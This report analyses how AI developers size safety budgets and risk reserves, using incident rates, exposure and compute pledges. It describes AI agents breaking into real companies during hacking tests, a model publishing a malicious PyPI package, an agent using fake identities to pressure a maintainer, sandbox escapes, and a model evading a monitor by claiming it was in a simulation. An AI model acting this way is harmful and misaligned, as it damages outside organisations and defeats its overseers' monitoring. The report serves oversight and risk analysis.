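# How AI developers set safety budgets and risk reserves, and how far past incidents drive them

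## What safety budgets and risk reserves are

A safety budget is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer of advanced AI, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, devotes to preventing and detecting harm from its systems, along with the delays it accepts to do so. A risk reserve is whatever the developer keeps available to pay for losses that those efforts don't prevent. The developer has to decide how large to make the budget and how much loss it wants the reserve to cover.

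Money can be the smaller part of a safety budget. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Those engineers were already on the payroll, so the move need not have added much to the wage bill, but the company gave up the products they would otherwise have built.

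In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued that the risk of an AI disaster depends on which safeguards developers build, how they test them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being a fixed chance. Because developers can affect the risk, they have reason to set a safety budget. Amodei also conceded that nobody can bring the risk to exactly zero, and a reserve is for what remains. The loss a developer must be ready for therefore depends on how much it has already spent on avoiding it.

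### Incidents, near misses and exposure

An incident is an event in which an AI system, or someone's misuse of one, led to harm or unauthorised access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. A misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment had given the models internet access.

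Official definitions are somewhat narrower. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that has proposed common terms for AI failures, uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists four kinds: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect certain rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Under that wording, it is debatable whether an intrusion counts if the model looked around a system and left without doing damage. A developer setting a budget does better to count it, because the developer's defences still failed completely and it still has to investigate and deal with the system's owner.

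A near miss is an event that could have become an incident, but someone stopped it or it happened to do no harm. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for models that had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it tests them. It found that models had exploited various faults in how staff had configured the sandboxes, but that this had not compromised any outside system. The OECD would class such events as hazards, its term for potentially harmful events.

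Developers choose where to draw the line between the two, and the choice affects their budgets. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries, treats how far a risk has materialised as one of seven dimensions of a reporting system, along with others such as who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. A developer that counts only completed break-ins would record no incidents from the sandbox faults, whereas counting near misses would give it a list of warnings before anyone outside the company had been harmed.

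Exposure is the amount of activity that could produce an incident. For AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, the simplest measure is the number of runs, or attempts at a task. A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic found its three affected organisations by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. That is one organisation for every 47,000 runs, a far lower rate than three in 500.

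Runs also differ in how dangerous they are. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of its models with reduced safeguards to see what the models can do, and it believes that hacking tests push a model to persist and to find creative ways around obstacles. One such run carries more exposure than a customer's request that a safeguarded model tidy a spreadsheet. A good measure of exposure therefore weights runs by what the system can do and what it can access, although choosing the weights takes judgement. For the same reason, the figure of one in 47,000 is a poor guide to ordinary use.

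### Expected loss and tail loss

Expected loss is the average loss over a period. For incidents of one type:

expected loss = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × average cost of an incident

Multiplying the first two terms gives the expected number of incidents. Suppose a developer expects its coding agents to wrongly delete customers' files four times next year, at an average cost of $500,000 per incident. Its expected loss from these deletions is $2 million. The actual loss may well be nothing or $5 million, because the expected loss is an average over possible outcomes.

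A tail loss is a rare loss far larger than the average, and a short history is unlikely to contain one. If an event has a one-in-fifty chance of happening each year, the chance that ten years pass without it is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so most ten-year records would not include it. Records for AI agents with real autonomy cover far less than ten years. The expected loss includes tail losses, weighted by their small probability, and a large enough tail loss can outweigh everything else in the sum. A developer that calculates the average from its own short record leaves tail losses out, quite possibly without noticing.

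When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The risk section fills nearly a third of the 335-page document, and the dangers it lists include people using the company's models to develop weapons. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* gives examples of smaller losses, such as an agent that makes unauthorised transactions, an AI-enabled cyberattack that spreads through a supplier many firms share, and a robotic system that injures workers. Losses of that size could badly hurt a company and still be payable. For the most extreme harms, as the same article observes, insurance largely stops mattering, and so does any other reserve. There may be nobody left to pay or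 receive the money, so prevention is the only protection.

### Why a budget is not a reserve

Safety spending makes incidents rarer or less harmful. After July, for example, Anthropic built a classifier, a small automated checker that spots a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A reserve only affects who pays after an incident and whether the developer survives the payment.

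Banking regulators distinguish precisely between losses and spending on improvements. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for how much capital banks must hold, including capital against operational risks such as fraud, hacking and system failures. Its *Standardised approach* requires a bank recording an operational loss to include legal fees that follow directly from the event and the cost of repairs that restore the earlier position. The bank must exclude insurance premiums and any upgrades or improvements made afterwards. By the same logic, if an AI developer's agents broke into a company, the developer's payments to that company would be a loss covered by the reserve, while a new classifier built in response would belong to the safety budget. Because both bills arrive in the same month, a developer could easily combine them and record a safety improvement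 as a loss.

A company can have a strong safety budget and weak risk reserves. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called the delay substantial for an industry in which the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which seems fair. Yet a month earlier, Anthropic had told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reproduces the passage, in which Anthropic warns that it may face "potentially significant uninsured losses".

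A company's general cash is not a risk reserve. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had about $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and its share sale in November brought in $81 billion more. But it has also committed to buying computing capacity, chips and data-centre space that could cost as much as $807 billion over ten years, according to a New York Times tally repeated in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026), although some of those agreements are conditional. Money that a company plans to spend on chips is available to injured parties only if the company changes its plans. *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, reasonably concludes that the biggest developers could pay many of their liabilities but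 that a major incident could still overwhelm them.

Conversely, a rich technology conglomerate might set aside $30 billion for claims and let its agents run with no monitoring. It would have many accidents, though it could stay solvent through almost any of them. Compensation would help the people harmed, but it would not undo a death or make a stolen secret confidential again.

### What a budget can be tied to

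A developer can set its safety budget by looking at past incidents, present exposure or estimated future risk. In a steady business, the three may give similar answers. They diverge when use quadruples in a year with few incidents. Growth that fast is plausible. Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, although revenue also depends on prices and so is only a rough guide to use.

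A reactive budget changes in response to incidents that have already happened, so a year without incidents brings no increase and perhaps a cut. If the number of runs quadruples that year, spending per run falls by three quarters even if the total budget stays level, and the developer becomes less protected without anyone having decided that it should be.

If a safety budget is tied to exposure and use quadruples, spending quadruples too, even if nobody has been hurt, and spending per run stays the same. But a count of runs doesn't measure changes in the systems themselves. If this year's agents can break into networks and last year's could not, four times the budget may be too little. More money also doesn't always buy proportionally more protection. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments (the practice tasks on which its models learn by trial and reward) faster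 than its systems could vet them. A human had to adjudicate each one that its monitors flagged, and reviewers take time to hire and train, whatever the budget.

A budget tied to estimated future risk could rise by more or less than four times, depending partly on why the developer thinks the year was quiet. Its defences may have improved, it may have been lucky, or incidents may have happened that are not yet on record. In September 2026, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. Anyone counting published incidents in August would have missed all three. Good reasons to think the defences have improved would justify a smaller rise, while more capable agents would justify a larger one. A quiet year is some evidence about frequent, modest incidents but almost no evidence about rare, severe ones. The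 weakness of this approach is that the developer makes the estimate itself, so managers who want to spend less can find reasons to lower it.

A forward-looking rule sets a budget or reserve from present exposure and estimated future risk. Actual rules can mix approaches, as the Basel rule for operational risk does in setting reserves. It starts with a measure of the bank's size, drawn from its financial statements and averaged over three years, and charges 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. It then applies a multiplier based on the bank's own losses over the previous ten years. The multiplier equals one when fifteen times the average annual loss matches the size-based charge, and it falls below one when losses are lower than that.

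The exposure part of the rule lags behind growth, and the incident part lowers the requirement further after a year without losses. If a bank's size measure has long stood at €2 billion, its charge is €270 million, and with a multiplier of exactly one, that is what it must hold. If its business then quadruples to €8 billion in a year without losses, the three-year average rises only to €4 billion and the charge to €570 million, about double. The loss-free year also reduces the average loss, which brings the multiplier below one, so the bank has to hold less than €570 million. The Basel Committee lets national supervisors fix the multiplier at one for every bank, which removes this discount. Australia leaves loss history out and Canada includes it, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, so bank supervisors have not settled how much a loss-free record should count.

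### A hypothetical developer

An invented company makes it possible to compare these approaches with numbers. The figures below are round ones, and they describe no real developer.

| Input | Figure |
|---|---|
| Agent runs last year | 2 million |
| Incidents last year | 6 |
| Average cost of an incident | $10 million |
| Agent runs planned for next year | 8 million |
| Yearly chance of a severe event the developer has never seen | 1% |
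| Cost of that event | $20 billion |

Some of these inputs are more reliable than others. Last year's runs, incidents and costs come from the developer's own records, which are complete only if it detected every incident. The 8 million runs are a plan that the developer can change. The 1% and the $20 billion are judgements about an event the company has never experienced, and a year or two without one would do very little to show whether they are right.

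## How to measure what a developer devotes to safety

The figures for the invented developer leave out what it already devotes to safety, which it needs to know before it can set next year's budget. This amount is hard to find for real developers, partly because they rarely publish it and partly because safety work uses money, computing power, staff and time, which are hard to convert into a single unit.

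### Money

Money is the natural unit for comparing a safety budget with revenue or with the losses the budget should prevent. A single figure can include spending on salaries, chips, software and outside testers.

It also misses much of what a company gives up. Anthropic has told investors that its customers want more computing power than it has. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and each dollar brought in nearly seven dollars of revenue. The accounts record a dollar of computing for a safety experiment as one dollar. If Anthropic could have used the same chips to serve customers, the experiment cost it several times that in lost revenue, although the next customer may well be worth less than the average one.

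Relabelling other spending as safety can inflate the figure. In its prospectus, Anthropic made a $200 million commitment to work with governments on studying how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. One accountant might record that as safety and another as social research or public relations. The commitment is also a promise to spend, so a company that counts both the promise and the later payments counts the same money twice.

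### Computing power

Anthropic buys most of its computing power, or "compute", 12 to 18 months ahead and typically pays more per unit for anything it needs sooner, so a safety team that runs short can't easily buy more. How a company divides its compute is therefore good evidence of its priorities.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company reassessed its compute allocations every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. People who spoke to Kahn for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said that managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published research, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

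Measuring safety effort in compute leaves out work that depends mainly on people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, it cut risky workloads off from the internet and removed shared services that might have had weaknesses. Such work takes engineers' time but probably little compute. The measure also falls when safety work becomes more efficient. OpenAI's new monitoring system starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and passes only suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. If the company finds a detector that catches just as much with less compute, its safety compute will fall without making anyone less safe.

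A developer can most easily inflate this measure by counting a whole training run as safety work because part of it teaches the model to behave. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models. It could count all of those stages as safety work, even though they also make the models more useful.

### Staff

Headcount measures how many people a developer has who can judge whether a warning is real, and neither chips nor money can quickly replace them. It is also fairly easy to express as a share of the workforce. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, as thezvi notes from the prospectus. The roughly 150 product engineers it reassigned that spring equal just under 3% of that number, and were probably a larger share of the workforce at the time. This figure doesn't include people who were already doing safety work.

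A headcount doesn't show whether staff have the resources and influence they need to do their work. The Superalignment team had about 25 members when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", a shortage that a count of staff would not reveal. According to Kahn's sources, the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, was the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute, and he had no role in the team's work after November 2023.

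Companies can change their safety headcount by changing job titles, even if the work stays the same. When OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining members to other parts of the company, a count by team name would have fallen by 25, even if all of them had continued the same research. A developer could also add hundreds of people to its count by reclassifying its content moderators as safety staff. Automation will make headcount an even worse measure. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so its security headcount could shrink while the amount of work grows.

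### Delay

A developer that holds back a model loses time, which its rivals may use to catch up or pull ahead. OpenAI says that suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt it competitively, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Financial accounts have no line for this kind of loss, though it might show up years later as lower revenue than the developer would otherwise have earned.

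The length of a delay means little unless the developer discloses what stopped. The two-week pause that OpenAI announced in August 2026 applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and only for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs went ahead. A rough correction is to multiply the length of a pause by the share of research compute it affects. A two-week pause that stops 30% of research compute is equivalent to about four days of stopping all of it. Even that overstates the loss if the company uses the chips for other work in the meantime. If the chips stand idle, the company shouldn't also count them as safety compute, because that would count the same sacrifice twice.

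Delay is probably the easiest of the four to relabel, because large projects slip all the time. A laboratory that is waiting for chips or has a disappointing model can describe the wait as caution, and outsiders can't tell the difference unless the company published its original date. Even when a company is candid, the reason isn't always simple. Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But it said it had decided on the six-week delay it announced in November independently of any safety incident.

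The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has argued that a laboratory should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than wait for a fixed period. This seems right, because a company that waits six weeks and then trains the model whatever its tests found has gained very little safety from the delay. Disclosing the standard that the model had to meet is therefore at least as useful as disclosing the number of days.

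### Work with two purposes

Relabelling is hardest to detect when work really has two purposes, as much of the most valuable safety work does. For example, OpenAI's barriers around its research systems keep its models away from the internet, but they also keep intruders out, which any company with valuable secrets would pay for.

Training a model to follow instructions is even harder to classify. OpenAI describes alignment as making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight, and customers want much the same from a coding assistant. Part of this work is reducing reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. A model that fakes its results is a worse product and may also be more dangerous.

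If a developer counts all such work as safety, almost its entire research budget could qualify. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company's public benefit purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, which on a loose reading would cover everything Anthropic does. But counting none of this work would be absurd, because the safety budget would then exclude the barriers that stop an agent from breaking into other companies.

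A compromise is to count only the extra amount a developer spends because its systems could harm other people. Suppose isolating a research network costs $30 million, and the company would have spent $20 million anyway to keep out thieves and competitors. The extra amount is $10 million. But managers have to guess what they would have spent if their systems were harmless, and nobody can check the guess. The method also gives odd results when customers insist on safety. If banks refuse to buy an agent without strong monitoring, the developer would install it for commercial reasons alone, so the extra amount is zero even though the public gets the same protection.

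The extra amount is a reasonable measure of a developer's sacrifice, but someone who wants to know how well the developer has protected the public should count the monitoring in full. A developer can serve both kinds of reader by reporting dual-purpose work on a separate line. If it spends $100 million on work done only for safety and $300 million on dual-purpose work, its safety budget is between $100 million and $400 million. That range is wide, but a single figure within it would mostly reflect how the developer chose to label its work.

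### OpenAI's compute percentages

OpenAI has put percentages on its safety effort several times. They look comparable and are shares of quite different things.

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The 20% is a share of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by that month. The timing is much vaguer. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

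Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%. They were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, but five backed Leike's public complaint. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It could have argued that it hadn't yet broken its promise because most of the compute was due in the fourth year, but it had already disbanded the team that was supposed to use the compute.

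In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a different pledge but presented it as the one from July 2023. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* quotes his post, which committed "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety work throughout the company. The new pledge had no July 2023 cut-off and no four-year period. It also covered safety efforts of every kind, which gave OpenAI far more freedom over what to count, so a filter for ChatGPT might now qualify. The denominator had become "the computing resources", which could mean everything OpenAI has, and in that case Altman was promising far more compute than before. Windows Central mistakenly summarised the 20% minimum as "up to 20%".

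OpenAI's August 2026 estimate covers only monitoring, and puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it in training. At the time, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools in models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of its stronger Astra model with tools. It said the overhead varied substantially across workloads. As The Next Web points out, OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of the total goes to monitoring.

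eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* correctly measures monitoring against the work being monitored, but in the next sentence describes it as taking a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. Even if all the cluster's work were monitored, monitoring would take a sixth of its capacity, because 20 units of monitoring on top of 100 units of monitored work make 120.

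A month later, MIT Technology Review quoted OpenAI's Mark Chen as saying that 5 to 10% of compute had moved to safety. It is unclear whether he meant all of OpenAI's compute or only the part that its researchers use. The figure is also the increase in safety's share, so if safety work already used 4% of the same total, it would now use 9 to 14%. If Chen was including the new monitoring, adding his figure to the August estimate would count the monitoring twice.

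A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Suppose a company had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and has 1,000 now. Its researchers use 600 of those units, and it monitors 150 units of inference.

| Figure | Share of what | Units | Share of all current compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, July 2023, on the most generous timing | Compute secured by July 2023 (100 units) | 20 | 2% |
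| At least 20%, August 2024, on the widest reading | All current compute (1,000 units) | 200 or more | 20% or more |
| About 20%, August 2026 | Monitored inference (150 units) | 30 | 3% |
| 5 to 10%, September 2026 | All compute (1,000 units) or research compute (600 units) | 50 to 100, or 30 to 60 | 5 to 10%, or 3 to 6% |

On these assumptions, Chen's figure is the smallest of the four percentages but represents more compute than the original pledge and at least as much as the monitoring estimate. Other assumptions would change the order, and OpenAI hasn't published the numbers needed to determine it.

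### What outsiders can see

Publications are one measure that anyone can count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* (January 2026) covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model used each title to estimate the probabilities that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analysis rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time.

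Anthropic's share clearly trended downward, while OpenAI's was rising. DeepMind's had improved slightly after starting with a lot of applied and capabilities work. Anthropic's decline is surprising given its reputation, but it is weak evidence about resources. The analysis counts every publication equally, whether it took a weekend or a year, and a post on a company's front page is not comparable to an entry in an index of papers. Anthropic's share may have fallen just because its product teams started to write more. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one title can move an average year's share by about 17 percentage points before any smoothing. Security work, which companies have good reason to keep quiet about, hardly appears.

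Company accounts are more reliable, but they don't list safety spending separately. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, divides developers' spending into compute for research and development, compute for serving customers, staff and other costs. For 2025 it puts Anthropic's research compute at $4.1 billion out of $9.7 billion, or 42%. For two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026, the share was 45% at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025 and 59% at Z.ai in the first half. Safety spending could fall under any of these categories.

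Epoch AI took its Anthropic numbers from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative, but they have held up quite well. Its two compute categories total $6.8 billion, and the prospectus later put Anthropic's 2025 computing costs at $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal passage that thezvi quotes.

Anthropic's prospectus was the best opportunity so far for a separate safety figure, but it does not appear to contain one. The main costs that Tom's Hardware lists from it are serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource" and does not say how it divides that resource between research, training and customers. A separate figure might not have been flattering, since shareholders and the public want different things from it. In thezvi's view, Anthropic used the filing to play down how much it would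 pay for safety. A company could therefore have reason to present a smaller safety figure to investors and a larger one to everyone else.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026. Its highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic. No indicator is devoted to money, compute or headcount. The closest are technical safety research and support for outside researchers. The institute also sent the companies a survey with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, and five replied. Its starkest finding about resources is that it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Otherwise the grades reflect what seven reviewers thought of each company's practices, so they don't show how much a company spends on safety.

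Any dollar figure for a developer's safety spending is a guess unless it uses data from the company. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026. Safety's share would be about $300 million at 5% and about $1.2 billion at 20%, and the published accounts are compatible with both.

### A template for comparable disclosure

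Developers also have reasons to want better figures. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has complained that it must make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. A short annual table would help if every company used the same format.

| Line | What the developer reports | What it divides by |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Amount spent during the year, without pledges for later years | Operating costs, without changes in the value of financial instruments |
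| Computing power | Compute for safety research, safety training and monitoring, each on its own line | All compute used that year; for monitoring, also the compute monitored |
| Staff | Full-time equivalents, including contractors | All staff, counted the same way |
| Delay | Original date, actual date, reason, and the standard that the model had to meet | Share of research compute that stopped |
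| Dual-purpose work | Money, compute and staff for work that also has a commercial purpose, kept out of the lines above | The same totals |
| Changes in definition | Last year's figures, recalculated under this year's definitions | Last year's totals |

Companies would have to convert some entries, such as compute, to a common unit. Anthropic, for instance, runs its models on four makes of chip, and an hour on one is not equal to an hour on another. Companies would also have to let an auditor see the records, because outsiders couldn't otherwise verify the safety figures. OpenAI has already published a series of numbers on how well its models predict text, in the hope of creating a shared yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such values are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify them because they come from the company's internal code.

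The line on changes in definition would have been useful in August 2024. To fill it in, OpenAI would have had to publish how much compute its safety work had used in the previous year under both the July 2023 wording and Altman's.

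## Estimating future losses from past incidents and present exposure

To judge whether it spends enough on safety, a developer needs an estimate of next year's losses. It counts its past incidents, divides by exposure to get a rate, and puts an interval around the rate to allow for luck. Then it scales the rate to next year's exposure, multiplies by the average cost of an incident, and adds losses that its record doesn't contain. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing which incidents to count, which measure of exposure to use, and which losses to add.

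### Counting incidents and near misses

Counting even three incidents takes some care. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three that happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they took place over six runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, which happened to share its name with the exercise's fictional target. In another, the newer Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a third company.

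Six is the better number for estimating how often a model misbehaves, but three is better for estimating costs, since the company that Opus 4.7 attacked four times probably needs one investigation and one settlement.

Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. When Anthropic scanned them in August, it found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This raised the totals to four incidents and seven runs.

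The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar choice of units. In July 2026 it ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and lists 19 such actions. Most were part of a sustained effort by a single agent, which used fake identities it had invented to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI treats the whole episode as one incident, but the count would be 10 by run or 19 by action.

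Counting near misses separately is useful because they are more common than incidents, so changes in their number show up sooner. If exposure stays level, luck could easily explain a rise from six incidents to nine at one developer, but it would be unlikely to explain a rise from 60 near misses to 90.

Near misses help predict incidents only if the two share causes. During training, Anthropic measured how often its models reasoned their way around a constraint, which resembles, in milder form, the reasoning behind the PyPI attack. Late in training, this happened in 2.0% of episodes for Mythos 5 and 2.7% for Claude Opus 5. Yet Mythos 5 behaved far worse than Opus 5 when Anthropic later recreated the attack in a simulation. Ranking the models by their minor faults would therefore have given the wrong order, although they trained on different mixes of tasks, which makes the comparison less clear.

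### Dividing by exposure

The table below shows these counts as rates. The last column gives 95% intervals, the ranges of true rates that fit each count reasonably well.

| Count | Runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3 incidents | 141,006 | 21 per million | 4 to 62 per million |
| Anthropic, 6 runs | 141,006 | 43 per million | 16 to 93 per million |
| AISI, 10 runs | 122 | 8.2% | 4 to 15% |
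| AISI, Mythos 5 only, 9 runs | 43 | 21% | 10 to 36% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only, 1 run | 35 | 2.9% | 0.1 to 15% |
| AISI, the other five models, 0 runs | 44 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

AISI's rate per run is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's. Much of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. AISI divided by attempts at one hard challenge, all with internet access available, whereas Anthropic divided by every run it had identified in which Claude could have obtained internet access during a hacking evaluation. In most of those runs, Claude presumably had no reason to look for it.

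Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. Automated filters passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for a closer look, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. That is a rate of one in 120 million, compared with one in 47,000 in the first review, and it fell mainly because the denominator grew. All four incidents took place in environments that one outside company, Irregular, had built, so the most informative denominator would be the number of runs in those environments with the internet mistakenly left on. That number must be smaller than the total Anthropic searched, so the rate would be higher.

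None of these rates describes ordinary use, because a customer's coding agent rarely works under any of the following conditions. In both organisations' tests, staff told the models to attack something and switched off the safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's models could reach the internet only because of a mistake, and they had been told they couldn't. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, and some of its prompts falsely implied that the agent could not solve the challenge without going out of bounds.

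To convert a test rate into a rate for ordinary use, a developer would have to multiply it by the share of customers' tasks that resemble the test and by the chance that the safeguards fail. Both numbers are hard to find. Anthropic checked its released hacking classifiers against its first three incidents and found that they would have blocked all three, but with so few cases, a failure rate as high as 63% would still fit the result.

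### Incidents missing from the record

An incident count includes only the incidents that somebody noticed. If a developer detects half of its incidents, six recorded incidents imply about twelve actual ones, and the expected number for next year doubles too. The cost may not quite double, because an unnoticed incident is unlikely to lead to a claim.

Detection can be poor. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. AISI found its incident after an agent set off a general security alarm by sending data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about half after Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning.

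Incident counts also depend on when people look for incidents. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Two testers reported further cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a burst in the summer of 2026, although some occurred in January and April.

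Public incident databases are a weak basis for estimating incident rates. The OECD's monitor gathers events from news coverage, and one entry, *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, classifies a plan to recruit 32 safety and security specialists as an AI hazard. According to the AI-generated explanation beside it, nobody reported any harm. The hazard count can therefore rise when a developer hires safety staff.

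News-based counts also leave out how much AI systems are used, so they don't give an incident rate. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that recorded incidents of misuse and crime are still rising rapidly, but if use is growing just as fast, the risk per run hasn't changed. An incident database is more useful as a list of things that can go wrong, which a developer can check against its own systems.

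Cybercrime figures suggest that actual losses can far exceed reported ones, even where reporting is well established. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats the $16.6 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. For the total, it uses an estimate from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The central estimate is 30 times the reported figure, but underreporting accounts for only part of the difference, because the estimate covers the whole world and includes what organisations spend on defence.

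### The hypothetical developer's losses

The invented developer had six incidents in 2 million runs, or 3 per million. Suppose it detected all of them. Six is still a small number, and the same developer with the same systems could easily have had four or nine. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k incidents) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

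Here m is the average number of incidents the developer would have if it could repeat the year many times. The 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 13.1. If m were 2.2, the chance of six or more incidents would be only 2.5%, and if m were 13.1, the chance of six or fewer would also be 2.5%.

It plans 8 million runs next year. The table shows the remaining steps for the central estimate and both ends of the interval. Only the displayed figures are rounded.

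| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average incidents in 2 million runs | 2.2 | 6 | 13.1 |
| Rate per million runs | 1.1 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Expected incidents in 8 million runs | 8.8 | 24 | 52.2 |
| Cost at $10 million each | $88 million | $240 million | $522 million |
| Severe event, 1% chance of $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss | $288 million | $440 million | $722 million |

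Managers who expect last year's $60 million bill to repeat would be planning for about a seventh of the $440 million. Of the $380 million difference, $180 million comes from growth in exposure and $200 million from the severe event.

The range in the last row is too narrow because it allows for uncertainty about the rate but not for chance variation next year. Even if the true rate is 3 per million, the number of incidents will usually fall between 15 and 34. The average cost is also uncertain. If five of the six incidents cost $2 million each and the other cost $50 million, the average is $10 million, but most of that comes from one incident.

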